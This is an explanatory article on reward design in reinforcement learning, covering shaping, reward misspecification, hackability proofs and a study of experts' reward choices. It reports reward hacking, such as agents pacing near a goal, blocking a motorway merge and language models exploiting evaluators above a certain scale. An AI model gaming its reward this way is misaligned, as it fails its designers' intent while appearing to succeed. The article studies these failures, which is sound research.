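# Reward design as an empirical process: why intuitions about rewards fail, and how to plot and check a reward before training

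## What is a reward function, and what makes one right?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. A designer writes a reward function, which gives a number for each step the program takes, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of that reward as possible. Reinforcement learning has had large successes in Go, chess and poker, in cooling data centres and in fine-tuning language models. Writing the reward function is called reward design, and textbooks cover it only briefly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) counted four paragraphs in the standard text by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto on how to design a reward when there is no known performance measure to copy.

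### From rewards to returns

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is what it acts on. At each time step the agent is in some state, such as a cell on a grid, a position on a chessboard, or the joint angles and speeds of a robot arm. A state variable is one measured quantity in the state, such as a single angle or speed. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on the state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process.

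Most practical reward functions add up several terms, called reward components. In 2018, Isele and colleagues published a reward function for a car crossing an intersection with a blocked view. It has three components: −0.01 for every step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the far side.

The algorithm does not maximise the reward of any single step. It maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory:

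G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after twenty steps adds only about 1.2 to the return, compared with the full 10 when γ = 1. Most environments involve chance, so the same policy can produce many trajectories. The algorithm therefore tries to maximize the expected return, which is the average of the returns from those trajectories, weighted by their probability.

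Reward functions have other names in other fields. Control engineers minimise a cost function and economists speak of expected utility, so much of what goes wrong with rewards can go wrong there too.

### The reward and the task metric

A designer judges the trained agent by a task metric, such as the share of games it wins or its average delivery time. Using that metric as the reward can be a poor choice even when the metric is correct.

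Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, took their cue from evolution. Reproductive success is the measure of an animal's life, but the animal learns from nearer signals that evolution has built into it. They defined the best reward as the one that leads a given learner to the highest fitness, on average, across the environments it may meet. In symbols, the reward design problem is:

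R* = argmax over R of E[F(A(R))]

R is a reward function from a set of candidates. A is the agent, including its learning algorithm, and A(R) is the history that results when the agent learns from R in one environment. F is the fitness function, which serves as the task metric. It assigns a number to the whole history, including the agent's poor performance early in learning. E is the average over environments and over the randomness in each run. The argmax selects R*, the candidate with the highest average fitness.

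Their Hungry-Thirsty experiment shows how much R* can differ from F. An agent lives on a grid of 36 cells with food in one corner and water in another. It gains one unit of fitness for each time step at which it is not hungry. Drinking does not add fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and after a drink it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned one number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

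The natural choice, a positive reward for being fed and zero for everything else, did very badly. The best reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1.0 when it was only thirsty, and 0.5 when it was neither. The 0.04 gap between the first two values is a penalty for thirst, even though the fitness function does not include thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a lot. Under some other reward functions, agents stayed watered far more of the time but ate too seldom.

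Singh and colleagues suspect that the natural choice failed because it had no negative values. Their learner began with estimates close to zero for every action, so small negative rewards soon make the actions it has tried look worse than those it has not, which leads it to explore. This effect depends on the learner, not on food or water. R* is therefore the best reward for a particular learning context, meaning an algorithm, its settings and an environment, and may not remain the best if any of the three changes. The experiment is small, with one simple algorithm on one grid, but R* depends on A by definition.

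### Aligned rewards

A reward function can be right in a second sense, which does not depend on the learner. Any reward function orders trajectories by their returns and policies by their expected returns. The people affected by the agent's behaviour have their own ordering. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, define a perfectly aligned reward function as one that orders probability distributions over outcomes the same way those people do.

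The definition has to mention probability because a reward function can put outcomes in the right order and still favor the wrong risks. Suppose a self-driving car earns 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. That order is right, but a 90% chance of arriving with a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 4, which beats staying parked, and hardly anybody would accept that risk. The definition also assumes that people have a settled ordering for the reward to match. This is harmless for one person and a board game, but it is a large assumption for a car that has to satisfy passengers, pedestrians and regulators.

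Knox illustrates the idea with a gridworld, a toy environment in which the agent moves one cell at a time north, south, east or west. The designer wants the agent to reach a goal cell in the least time on average. Rewards are not discounted, and the run ends when the agent reaches the goal. The table gives the returns of three candidate rewards for an agent that starts four cells from the goal on an open grid.

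| Reward | Straight to the goal (4 steps) | One step back, then straight there (6 steps) | Pacing back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step | −4 | −6 | falls without limit |
| +1 for a step towards the goal, 0 otherwise | 4 | 5 | grows without limit |
| 0 for a step towards the goal, −1 otherwise | 0 | −1 | falls without limit |

A reward of −1 per step is aligned because the return is minus the time to the goal, so maximising the expected return is the same as minimising the average time.

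The second reward fails, although it sounds just as sensible. It rewards each step towards the goal, so an agent can keep earning reward by moving back and forth without ever arriving. A single step backwards raises the return from 4 to 5. This is a simple case of reward hacking, behaviour that earns high reward while failing the designer's intent. Only severe discounting prevents this. From one cell away, arriving earns 1, while pacing for ever earns γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²). That exceeds 1 for every γ above about 0.62, including the 0.99 that Singh and colleagues used.

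The third reward is harder to judge because its best policy on this grid is the right one. However, its return is minus the number of wrong moves, which is not the same as minus the time taken. If bumping into the edge leaves the agent in place, three bumps waste three steps and score −3, while two steps backwards waste four steps, counting the two needed to return, and score −2, so the slower run ranks higher. The reward also encodes the designer's own solution, so it is wrong if the goal moves or the designer misjudges which way leads there, whereas −1 per step remains right in both cases.

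Adding the same number to every reward can change the task. Adding 2 to every reward in the first row makes the agent earn +1 per step, so the longest run becomes the best one. Knox notes that such a shift doesn't change the task when all trajectories from a given state have the same length, but most tasks that end in success or failure don't meet this condition. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes the task.

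He advises looking for a reward whose return has a plain meaning. In the gridworld, the return measures time. In a game without draws, if the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning.

### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and shaping

That win-or-nothing reward is sparse, meaning it is non-zero only at rare events such as success. A dense reward gives a signal on most steps. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward which exactly matches the true task metric is often sparse, and that sparse rewards can be hard to learn from. An agent that has never succeeded gets zero for every trajectory, so the algorithm has no basis for changing anything. Once the agent does succeed, the algorithm still has to work out which of several thousand actions contributed to the success.

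Reward shaping therefore adds reward that hints at good behaviour, to speed up learning. The agent trains on R + F, where R is the true reward and F is the shaping reward (unrelated to the fitness function above). Textbooks warn against shaping, and Knox and colleagues condense the textbooks' advice to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them".

Any reward with several components makes the agent trade one thing against another, but a hint can make it give up an outcome people care about for something that doesn't matter in itself. Knox and colleagues use the example of a car. People care about both fuel costs and collisions, and weighting the two correctly produces trades that people would accept. Staying in lane, however, is a heuristic. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving over to give room to a pedestrian who is behaving erratically, so it trades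 the pedestrian's safety for staying in lane.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a classic failure of shaping. The agent was meant to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). Half of each circle earned reward and the other half brought no penalty, which is also why the gridworld agent paced.

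### Hints that leave the task alone

In lecture slides on the standard remedy, Klassen reduces the bicycle example to arithmetic. Four states lie in a row. Each move along the row, forwards or backwards, gives a reward of −1, and the move from the last state to the goal gives 100. A straight ride from the first state returns −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. If each move forwards along the row also earns a bonus of 3, the straight ride returns 106, but going forwards and then back returns (−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1. Repeating that detour always raises the return, so the best ride never reaches the goal.

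The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. Then pay the agent for the change in potential as it moves from s to the next state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, the shaping rewards around a loop from A to B to C and back to A are Φ(B) − Φ(A), Φ(C) − Φ(B) and Φ(A) − Φ(C). Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the rewards sum to zero, and the same cancellation happens in a loop of any length. In Klassen's row the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 for the goal as well. A forward move still gains 3, but a backward move now loses 3, so the detour returns (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as with no bonus. The straight ride still returns 106, which is 9 more than the original 97, and every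 other route from the first state to the goal also gains 9.

The general argument is similar. Over a run of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The first term shrinks toward zero over a long discounted run, and if the run ends, the convention is to set the final potential to zero. That leaves −Φ(first state), which the agent's actions can't change. Every policy's expected return from a given state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of all policies stays the same, including those below the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result, that a shaping reward of any other form can make a worse policy rank first unless the designer knows more about the environment.

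Potential-based shaping mathematically resembles height on a hill, where a walker who returns to the starting point has gained no height, whatever the path. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) makes the resemblance exact by treating this kind of shaping as a gradient on a graph of states. The idea is older than its usual citation. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975 and trace shaping itself to B. F. Skinner's animal experiments in the 1930s.

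The ideal potential is the true value of each state, which is the expected return under the best policy. Then the best action in each state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent need only look one step ahead. If the designer knew these values, the agent would not need to learn, but a rough estimate may be enough. For example, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, for a grid on which each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction.

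The random slips in that example satisfy a condition of the theorem. Without discounting, every policy must eventually reach an end state, and with slips even an agent that paces back and forth eventually reaches the goal. Knox remarks that people often overlook such conditions. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner with these shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that has no shaping but starts with the potential in its initial estimates. Sutton and Barto recommend using the initial estimates to give the learner a designer's knowledge about good behaviour. This kind of shaping affects the learner without changing the task, so if R was misaligned before the shaping, it is still misaligned afterwards.

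### The loop of reward design

A designer is thus pulled between a reward that says what people want and one that an algorithm can learn from. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) puts shaped and proxy rewards at one extreme, easy to optimise but possibly biased, and binary success flags in robotics at the other, well aligned but often too sparse. In practice most designers settle the matter by trial and error. The name for this is iterative reward design, and it has four steps:

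1. Propose a reward function.
2. Train a policy on it.
3. Evaluate the policy's behaviour.
4. Revise the reward function, and repeat as needed.

On the gridworld, a designer might propose +1 for each step towards the goal, train an agent, find it pacing back and forth beside the goal, and switch to −1 per step. The cause of a failure is rarely this easy to see. Knox lists choosing a learning algorithm as a separate step before training, and that choice affects everything the designer sees in step 3. A robot that never reaches its target may have a bad reward, or it may have a good reward and too little training, and its behavior can look the same in both cases.

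## Why can a reward not be fully specified in advance?

There are five arguments that, outside games and other closed tasks, a designer can rarely write the right reward at the start, train once and stop. If designers could do this, iterative reward design would be unnecessary. Some of the arguments rest on experiments or proofs, and one on little more than designers' experience. All five compare a true reward, which matches what people want, with a proxy reward, which is what the designer writes.

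### Outcomes left off the list

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room with a vase in its path. Leaving the vase out of the reward is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so if going round it takes even slightly longer, the best policy knocks it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short-circuit a socket or damage a wall, and it may not be feasible to list everything. Amodei and colleagues expect such side effects to be harmful on average, because people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and most changes disturb that arrangement.

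For driving, Knox and colleagues list eight kinds of outcome that matter: progress to the destination, time spent driving, collisions, obeying the law, fuel consumption, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. The last includes effects on cyclists, pedestrians, the road authority and the climate. The weights on these outcomes depend on whose interests count, and passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators and local residents want different things. The weights also vary by region, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that good driving depends on the weather and on whether the road is urban. Official measures are much narrower. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, which covers at most two of the eight outcomes. It is the distance driven for each time the automatic mode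 switches off or a safety driver takes over.

Some listed outcomes are also hard to put into numbers. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and there is no obvious way to express these in a common unit. Late braking can frighten passengers even when the car was never in danger.

However, an omission does not always do harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, a set of rooms with a higher proxy score than another is never worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. Roughly, an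 omission is safe in this example if the rooms left out are together worth no more than any single room included. But a designer can check this only by thinking of the missing items and valuing them.

A general penalty for changing the environment might protect vases that nobody listed. Amodei and colleagues discuss several versions and find problems with each. If the penalty measures the distance from the starting state, the robot has a reason to prevent all change, including changes that other people make. It is better to compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can cause harm when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

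### Environments nobody foresaw

A list that is complete for one environment may be incomplete for the next. In the gridworld, −1 per step was an aligned reward because nothing on the grid mattered except time. The same reward fails if there is lava two steps from the start, the goal is four steps away, and the run ends when the lava destroys the robot. Driving into the lava then returns −2 and reaching the goal returns −4, so the best policy is to drive into the lava.

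Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed a method for this kind of problem. Their imaginary designer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training map contains no lava, so her reward does not mention it, but the robot later meets some. Inverse reward design treats the reward that Alice wrote as evidence about the reward she intended. It assumes that she is more likely to write a given reward the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment:

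P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the list of weights Alice wrote, one for each feature, such as grass or dirt, and w* is the list she intended. The training environment is M̃. A trajectory is ξ, and φ(ξ) counts its features, such as the number of steps on grass, so w* · φ(ξ) is the trajectory's true return. E is the average over the trajectories a robot would follow in M̃ if it were maximising the reward defined by w̃. Alice's skill is β. At β = 0 she picks weights at random, and as β grows, bad choices become very unlikely.

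By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate for w* is proportional to this likelihood times the candidate's prior probability. The training map has no lava, so the lava weight in w* is always multiplied by a count of zero lava steps, whatever reward Alice writes. A lava weight of −100 therefore explains her reward exactly as well as a weight of 0, and her reward provides no information about lava.

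To plan with this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew a sample of candidate rewards and had the robot choose the path whose worst result across the sample was best. Some candidates penalize lava heavily, so the robot goes around it. Planning for the average of the candidates would ignore the uncertainty, because it is equivalent to planning with a single reward.

They tested the method on gridworlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps contained 5% lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, the robot saw terrain only as 50 noisy numbers, and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. The method still worked when the reward was a linear function of those numbers. When a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, it could mistake lava for the target,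 so both the method and a robot that took Alice's reward literally did worse.

With this method, however, the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would steer clear of a giant pot of gold. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one, and the experiments used simulated designers rather than people. In a follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the robot ask the designer to choose between reward functions, picking the questions that would reveal most about the true reward. This did substantially better than the original method in test environments.

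If two rewards produce the same behaviour in training, watching the agent in training cannot show which one the designer needs. This is true regardless of how well either method works.

### Stronger optimisers

A proxy can also fail in an unchanged environment because the algorithm gets better at maximising it. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that a cleaning robot's success is normally proportional to the bleach it uses. If the designer then rewards bleach use, the robot can earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

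Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of misspecified rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulated environments: road traffic; pandemic policy in a city modelled on Austin, Texas; insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes; and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies for the true reward, trained agents of different sizes on each, and measured both the proxy and the true reward. The largest neural networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

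| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell as agents grew | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Health cost too small | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
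| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of financial cost | Yes | No |

The clearest case is a motorway that cars join from a slip road. The true reward includes average commuting time, but the proxy uses average speed instead. Small agents merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents above a certain size kept their cars stopped on the slip road. The many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. Average commuting time also rose, because the passengers in the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

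A designer who tested the proxy only on small agents would have seen nothing wrong. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would not have helped much either, because the correlation was positive in most cases, including several in which the true reward fell. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing scores 50%.

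Four of the nine proxies caused no harm as the agents got larger. When the proxy penalized shooting in Riverraid, for example, larger agents flew better and scored more points. But size is only one measure of an agent's power, and longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement eventually lowered the true reward. The insulin result is weaker evidence of harm because it depends on Pan and colleagues' choice of true reward. The larger agents reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which raised the overall cost. Many patients would gladly pay more for that lower risk.

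Some Riverraid agents also exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, so they survived without shooting. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes such failures, which usually require repairing the environment, from those that require a new reward, though it concedes that the boundary is fuzzy.

Work on language models partly confirms the pattern. In the test environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models hacked their reward only above a certain scale, where probes also showed that they could reason about what the evaluator would accept. Safety training could partly suppress the hacking without removing that ability. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that hacking can happen without further training of the model that writes the answers. Sampling more answers and keeping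 the one with the highest proxy score can eventually lower the true reward. The effect was worse when the proxy was trained on fewer examples or when 25% of its training labels were wrong, so a better proxy helps.

Two theoretical papers suggest that the amount of optimisation matters as much as the proxy. Training for language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives that the damage from a flawed proxy grows exponentially as this penalty shrinks. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that a proxy with little of this information can improve on the present situation if the agent's capabilities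 are limited enough. A flawed reward's success with a weak agent is therefore not evidence that it will be good enough for a stronger one.

### What the theorems rule out

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return, and unhackable otherwise.

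"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that when an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable: one that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and a useless one that gives every policy the same return. (If the true reward itself is indifferent between all policies, any proxy is unhackable.) In the cleaning robot example, the proxy that left out the kitchen was safe as long as the robot either cleaned a room or did not, but it becomes hackable if the robot can clean a room with some probability. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the attic nine times out of ten and the kitchen every time scores only 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward.

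The general reason is that a policy's expected return is a sum over state-action pairs, where each pair contributes its reward times its expected number of visits, discounted where a discount factor applies. Two rewards that rank policies differently will always disagree about some small change in those visits, and policies that choose actions at random allow arbitrarily small changes. Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly the best under the proxy does not help, since that set still allows small changes in every direction. But if the set of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, provided that at least two of the policies differ in how often they visit states and actions. The proofs cover environments with finitely many states and actions.

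A hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, because the definition of hackability counts policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which would earn a low proxy return and a high true one. They call their definition "arguably too strict", and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability doesn't show whether the policy an agent ends up with is good or bad. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves its repaired proxy unhackable for a set of only two policies, the best one under the proxy and a reference policy. Skalse and colleagues' theorem still means that a designer can't simplify the true reward and be certain that every improvement on the proxy is harmless, unless something also limits the policies the agent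 can reach.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that a correct reward does not always exist if the reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The paper considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. Each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

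One example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. The acceptable policies are action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, or the reverse. If a reward makes both policies optimal, each action must be optimal in each state. Then taking the same action in both states is also optimal, which the designer wanted to exclude. Another example is a grid on which the agent may go in any direction as long as it never turns.

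In the grid example, a reward of −1 each time the agent turns can express the task if the state records the agent's last move as well as its position. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) stresses that the limits apply to rewards defined on the environment's own states. It adds that one of the counterexamples requires a reward to distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a reward made of several numbers instead of one can always pick out a given set of deterministic policies. The limits are therefore a reason to choose the state and the form of the reward carefully, but they do not make any particular goal permanently impossible to express.

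Abel and colleagues also have a result that favours specifying rewards in advance. They give an efficient algorithm that, for any finite environment, finds a Markov reward for a task or shows that none exists. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm computes how often each policy visits every state, does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action, and solves for a reward that ranks the acceptable policies higher. But the designer has to supply a complete description of the environment and a full list of acceptable policies. The description is needed because a task may have a correct reward in each of several environments but no single reward that is correct in all of them.

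### Designers who do not yet know what they want

All of this assumes the designer has a true reward in mind, even if it is hard to write down. Designers may instead discover what they want by seeing what an agent does. Knox and colleagues accept this as one of the few good reasons to change a reward after training, but they did not test how often it happens.

Knox and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to write a reward for driving. They began with a progress component, which rewarded the fraction of the route covered. Then they compared a policy that always stops exactly halfway with one that completes half of its trips and never starts the rest. Both have an expected progress of one half, but they would much rather have a taxi that cancels half the time than one that always leaves them halfway. The comparison still didn't settle what the component should be, because the value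 of a partial trip depends on what the passenger can do where the car stops.

Designers can also misjudge the agent rather than their own wishes. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces some misspecified rewards to users' mistaken beliefs about what the agent can do and their limited ability to work out what a reward will lead to. When these users see surprising behaviour and correct the reward, what they want has not changed. MacGlashan and colleagues found in 2017, as cited by Abel and colleagues, that the rewards people give a learning agent tend to depend on its whole policy, not just its current state. This fits the idea that people judge behaviour in context, but it does not show that their goals change either.

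This is the least tested of the five arguments. The taxi example both supports and weakens it, because Knox and colleagues had to consider some behaviour to find the flaw, but they could imagine that behaviour without training anything.

### When the outcome is known

Writing a reward in advance works best for tasks with a known outcome measure. The rules of chess define a win, nothing outside the board counts, and the rules don't change, so a stronger optimiser wins more often. Time to the goal works the same way on a grid where nothing else matters. Textbooks advise rewarding outcomes rather than methods, which is sound for these tasks and prevents a whole class of errors in others. For example, a cleaning robot that isn't rewarded for using bleach has no incentive to pour it down the drain.

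Money can play a similar role. Profit is the goal in stock trading, and Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every component of a driving reward in a currency. Some of the conversions already exist. For example, in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure used to weigh small reductions in the risk of death against their cost.

The advice is harder to follow when the outcome is clear but the agent cannot observe it directly. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn that reward by disabling its camera. Outcome measures also become incomplete as soon as a task involves the wider world. Time to the goal is a fine measure for a delivery robot until there are pedestrians, and then more outcomes have to be measured.

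So a reward for an open-ended task will almost always be incomplete when the designer first writes it, but many of its errors are visible before training. In the slip-road example, suppose twenty cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and letting one more car merge slows all twenty-one to 28. The average speed is 28 if the car merges and 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6, if it stays where it is, so the reward favours blocking the merge. A designer could have found this flaw by comparing the two trajectories on paper, without training an agent. The same check would have caught the agent that paces beside its goal and the taxi that stops halfway, but not the stalled plane in Riverraid, because a designer can't compare trajectories that depend on a bug nobody knows about.

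## What goes wrong when experts design rewards by intuition?

Comparing two trajectories on paper takes almost no effort, but few designers do it. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year and asked how they had judged their latest one. Eighteen had watched the agent after training and 15 had plotted a performance metric over time, but only two had scored example trajectories. Twenty-two of the 24 had refined the reward by trial and error. All eight teams of driving researchers who described their process to Knox and colleagues had done the same.

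The 24 practitioners worked at two US universities and in the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies. They could choose more than one answer. To draft a reward function, 15 used intuition about how the agent would learn, 15 borrowed somebody else's reward function, 13 built in knowledge of how the agent should behave, and 10 started from a performance objective. When an agent stopped improving at a poor level, 13 changed the reward and 11 changed the algorithm or its settings.

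A survey only records what designers say they do. To find out how well those methods work, Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design a reward for a task with a known right answer.

### A task with a known answer

The task was a modified version of the Hungry-Thirsty grid on which Singh, Lewis and Barto had searched for the best reward. The agent cannot eat while thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and the task metric is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. Walls block some moves, and each run lasts 200 steps.

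A reward function for this task is a list of four numbers, [a, b, c, d]:

- a is the reward for a step on which the agent is hungry and thirsty
- b is the reward when it is hungry but not thirsty
- c is the reward when it is thirsty but not hungry
- d is the reward when it is neither

The task metric is the reward [0, 0, 1, 1]. Every algorithm available in the study could learn from it, so nobody needed to shape the reward.

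Booth and colleagues recruited their 30 experts from four US research universities: 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. They had to have researched reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, one of three algorithms and its settings, and to train at least three agents while thinking aloud. The first 12 struggled with a grid six cells wide, so the other 18 got one four cells wide. Everyone earned $40, plus $10 if their submission finished in the top ten.

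While an agent trained, the screen showed the task metric, the return under the expert's own reward, and a map of where the agent spent its time, so the expert could see when an agent was collecting plenty of reward without eating.

The experts tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 97% of them shaped the reward. This was partly reasonable, because their bonus depended on performance summed over all of training, and a reward that speeds up learning can increase that sum even if the agent would have learned anyway. But when Booth and colleagues later tested 107 of the experts' rewards, the plain [0, 0, 1, 1] performed best for two of the three available algorithms.

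### Most of the rewards set the wrong task

Booth and colleagues judged the rewards separately from the learners by using value iteration, a method that computes a nearly optimal policy from a full description of the environment. For each layout, they ran it once with [0, 0, 1, 1] and once with the expert's reward and discount factor. If the two policies did equally well on the task metric over 100 test runs, the expert's reward was valid for that layout. There are 12 layouts, because the food can be in any of the four corners and the water in any of the other three.

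When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) were valid, but only 14 (47%) were valid when they were as far apart as possible. The other 16 experts wrote a reward whose best policy does the task badly in at least one layout, however well the algorithm learns. Experts did worse on the large grid, where the longest distance between food and water is 16 steps. Four of the 12 who used it wrote a reward that was valid at that distance, compared with ten of 18 on the small grid, where the longest distance is nine steps.

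Some experts may never have seen the layout in which their reward failed. Each training run placed the food and water in random corners, and only four of the 12 possible layouts had them in opposite corners. An expert who trained only the three required agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing one of those four. But the instructions said that the corners were random, so an expert could have worked out on paper how far apart the food and water could be.

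### Ranking states by how good they are

Most of the experts (83%) chose their rewards by judging how good it is to be in each state. For example, Participant 25 gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, the best state, and −1 to being both, the worst. They thought being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger, so they gave 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty.

Booth and colleagues report that the best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink for ever. A rough calculation that ignores discounting shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, and it earns 0.3 per step. An agent that walks to the food and gets there before it becomes thirsty earns:

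- 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way out
- about 10 × 1 = 10 while it eats, because thirst takes ten steps to arrive on average
- 9 × (−1) = −9 on the way back, when it is hungry and thirsty

A successful trip therefore earns 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step, which is less than half of what the agent gets for staying where it is. The chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. On the other trips the agent has to turn back without eating, and including them brings the average slightly below zero.

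The table repeats the calculation for other rewards and for food three steps away, the shortest distance on the small grid. It includes the failed trips and assumes that the agent turns back as soon as it is thirsty. The figures are rough average rewards per step.

| Reward | Stay at the water | Travel, food 3 steps away | Travel, food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task metric [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
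| Participant 25 [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 0.3 | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| Participant 23 [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Participant 25's order, smaller numbers [−0.02, 0, −0.01, 1] | 0 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

By this estimate, participant 25's reward favours eating when the food is close and drinking when it is far away. Changing the 0.3 to zero would not fix this. Staying at the water would then earn nothing, but the agent would still lose more than 2 on the average trip, because it loses 1 for every step it walks back thirsty. Participant 5 noticed the same problem in another reward and therefore said that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too large.

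The last row of the table ranks the four states exactly as participant 25 did, yet travelling beats staying at both distances, so the ranking did not cause the reward to fail. A ranking doesn't specify how many steps in one state are worth a step in another, which matters because the algorithm adds up the rewards from every step. Nine thirsty steps at −1 nearly cancel ten steps of eating at +1, which is hard to see when looking at the four states one at a time.

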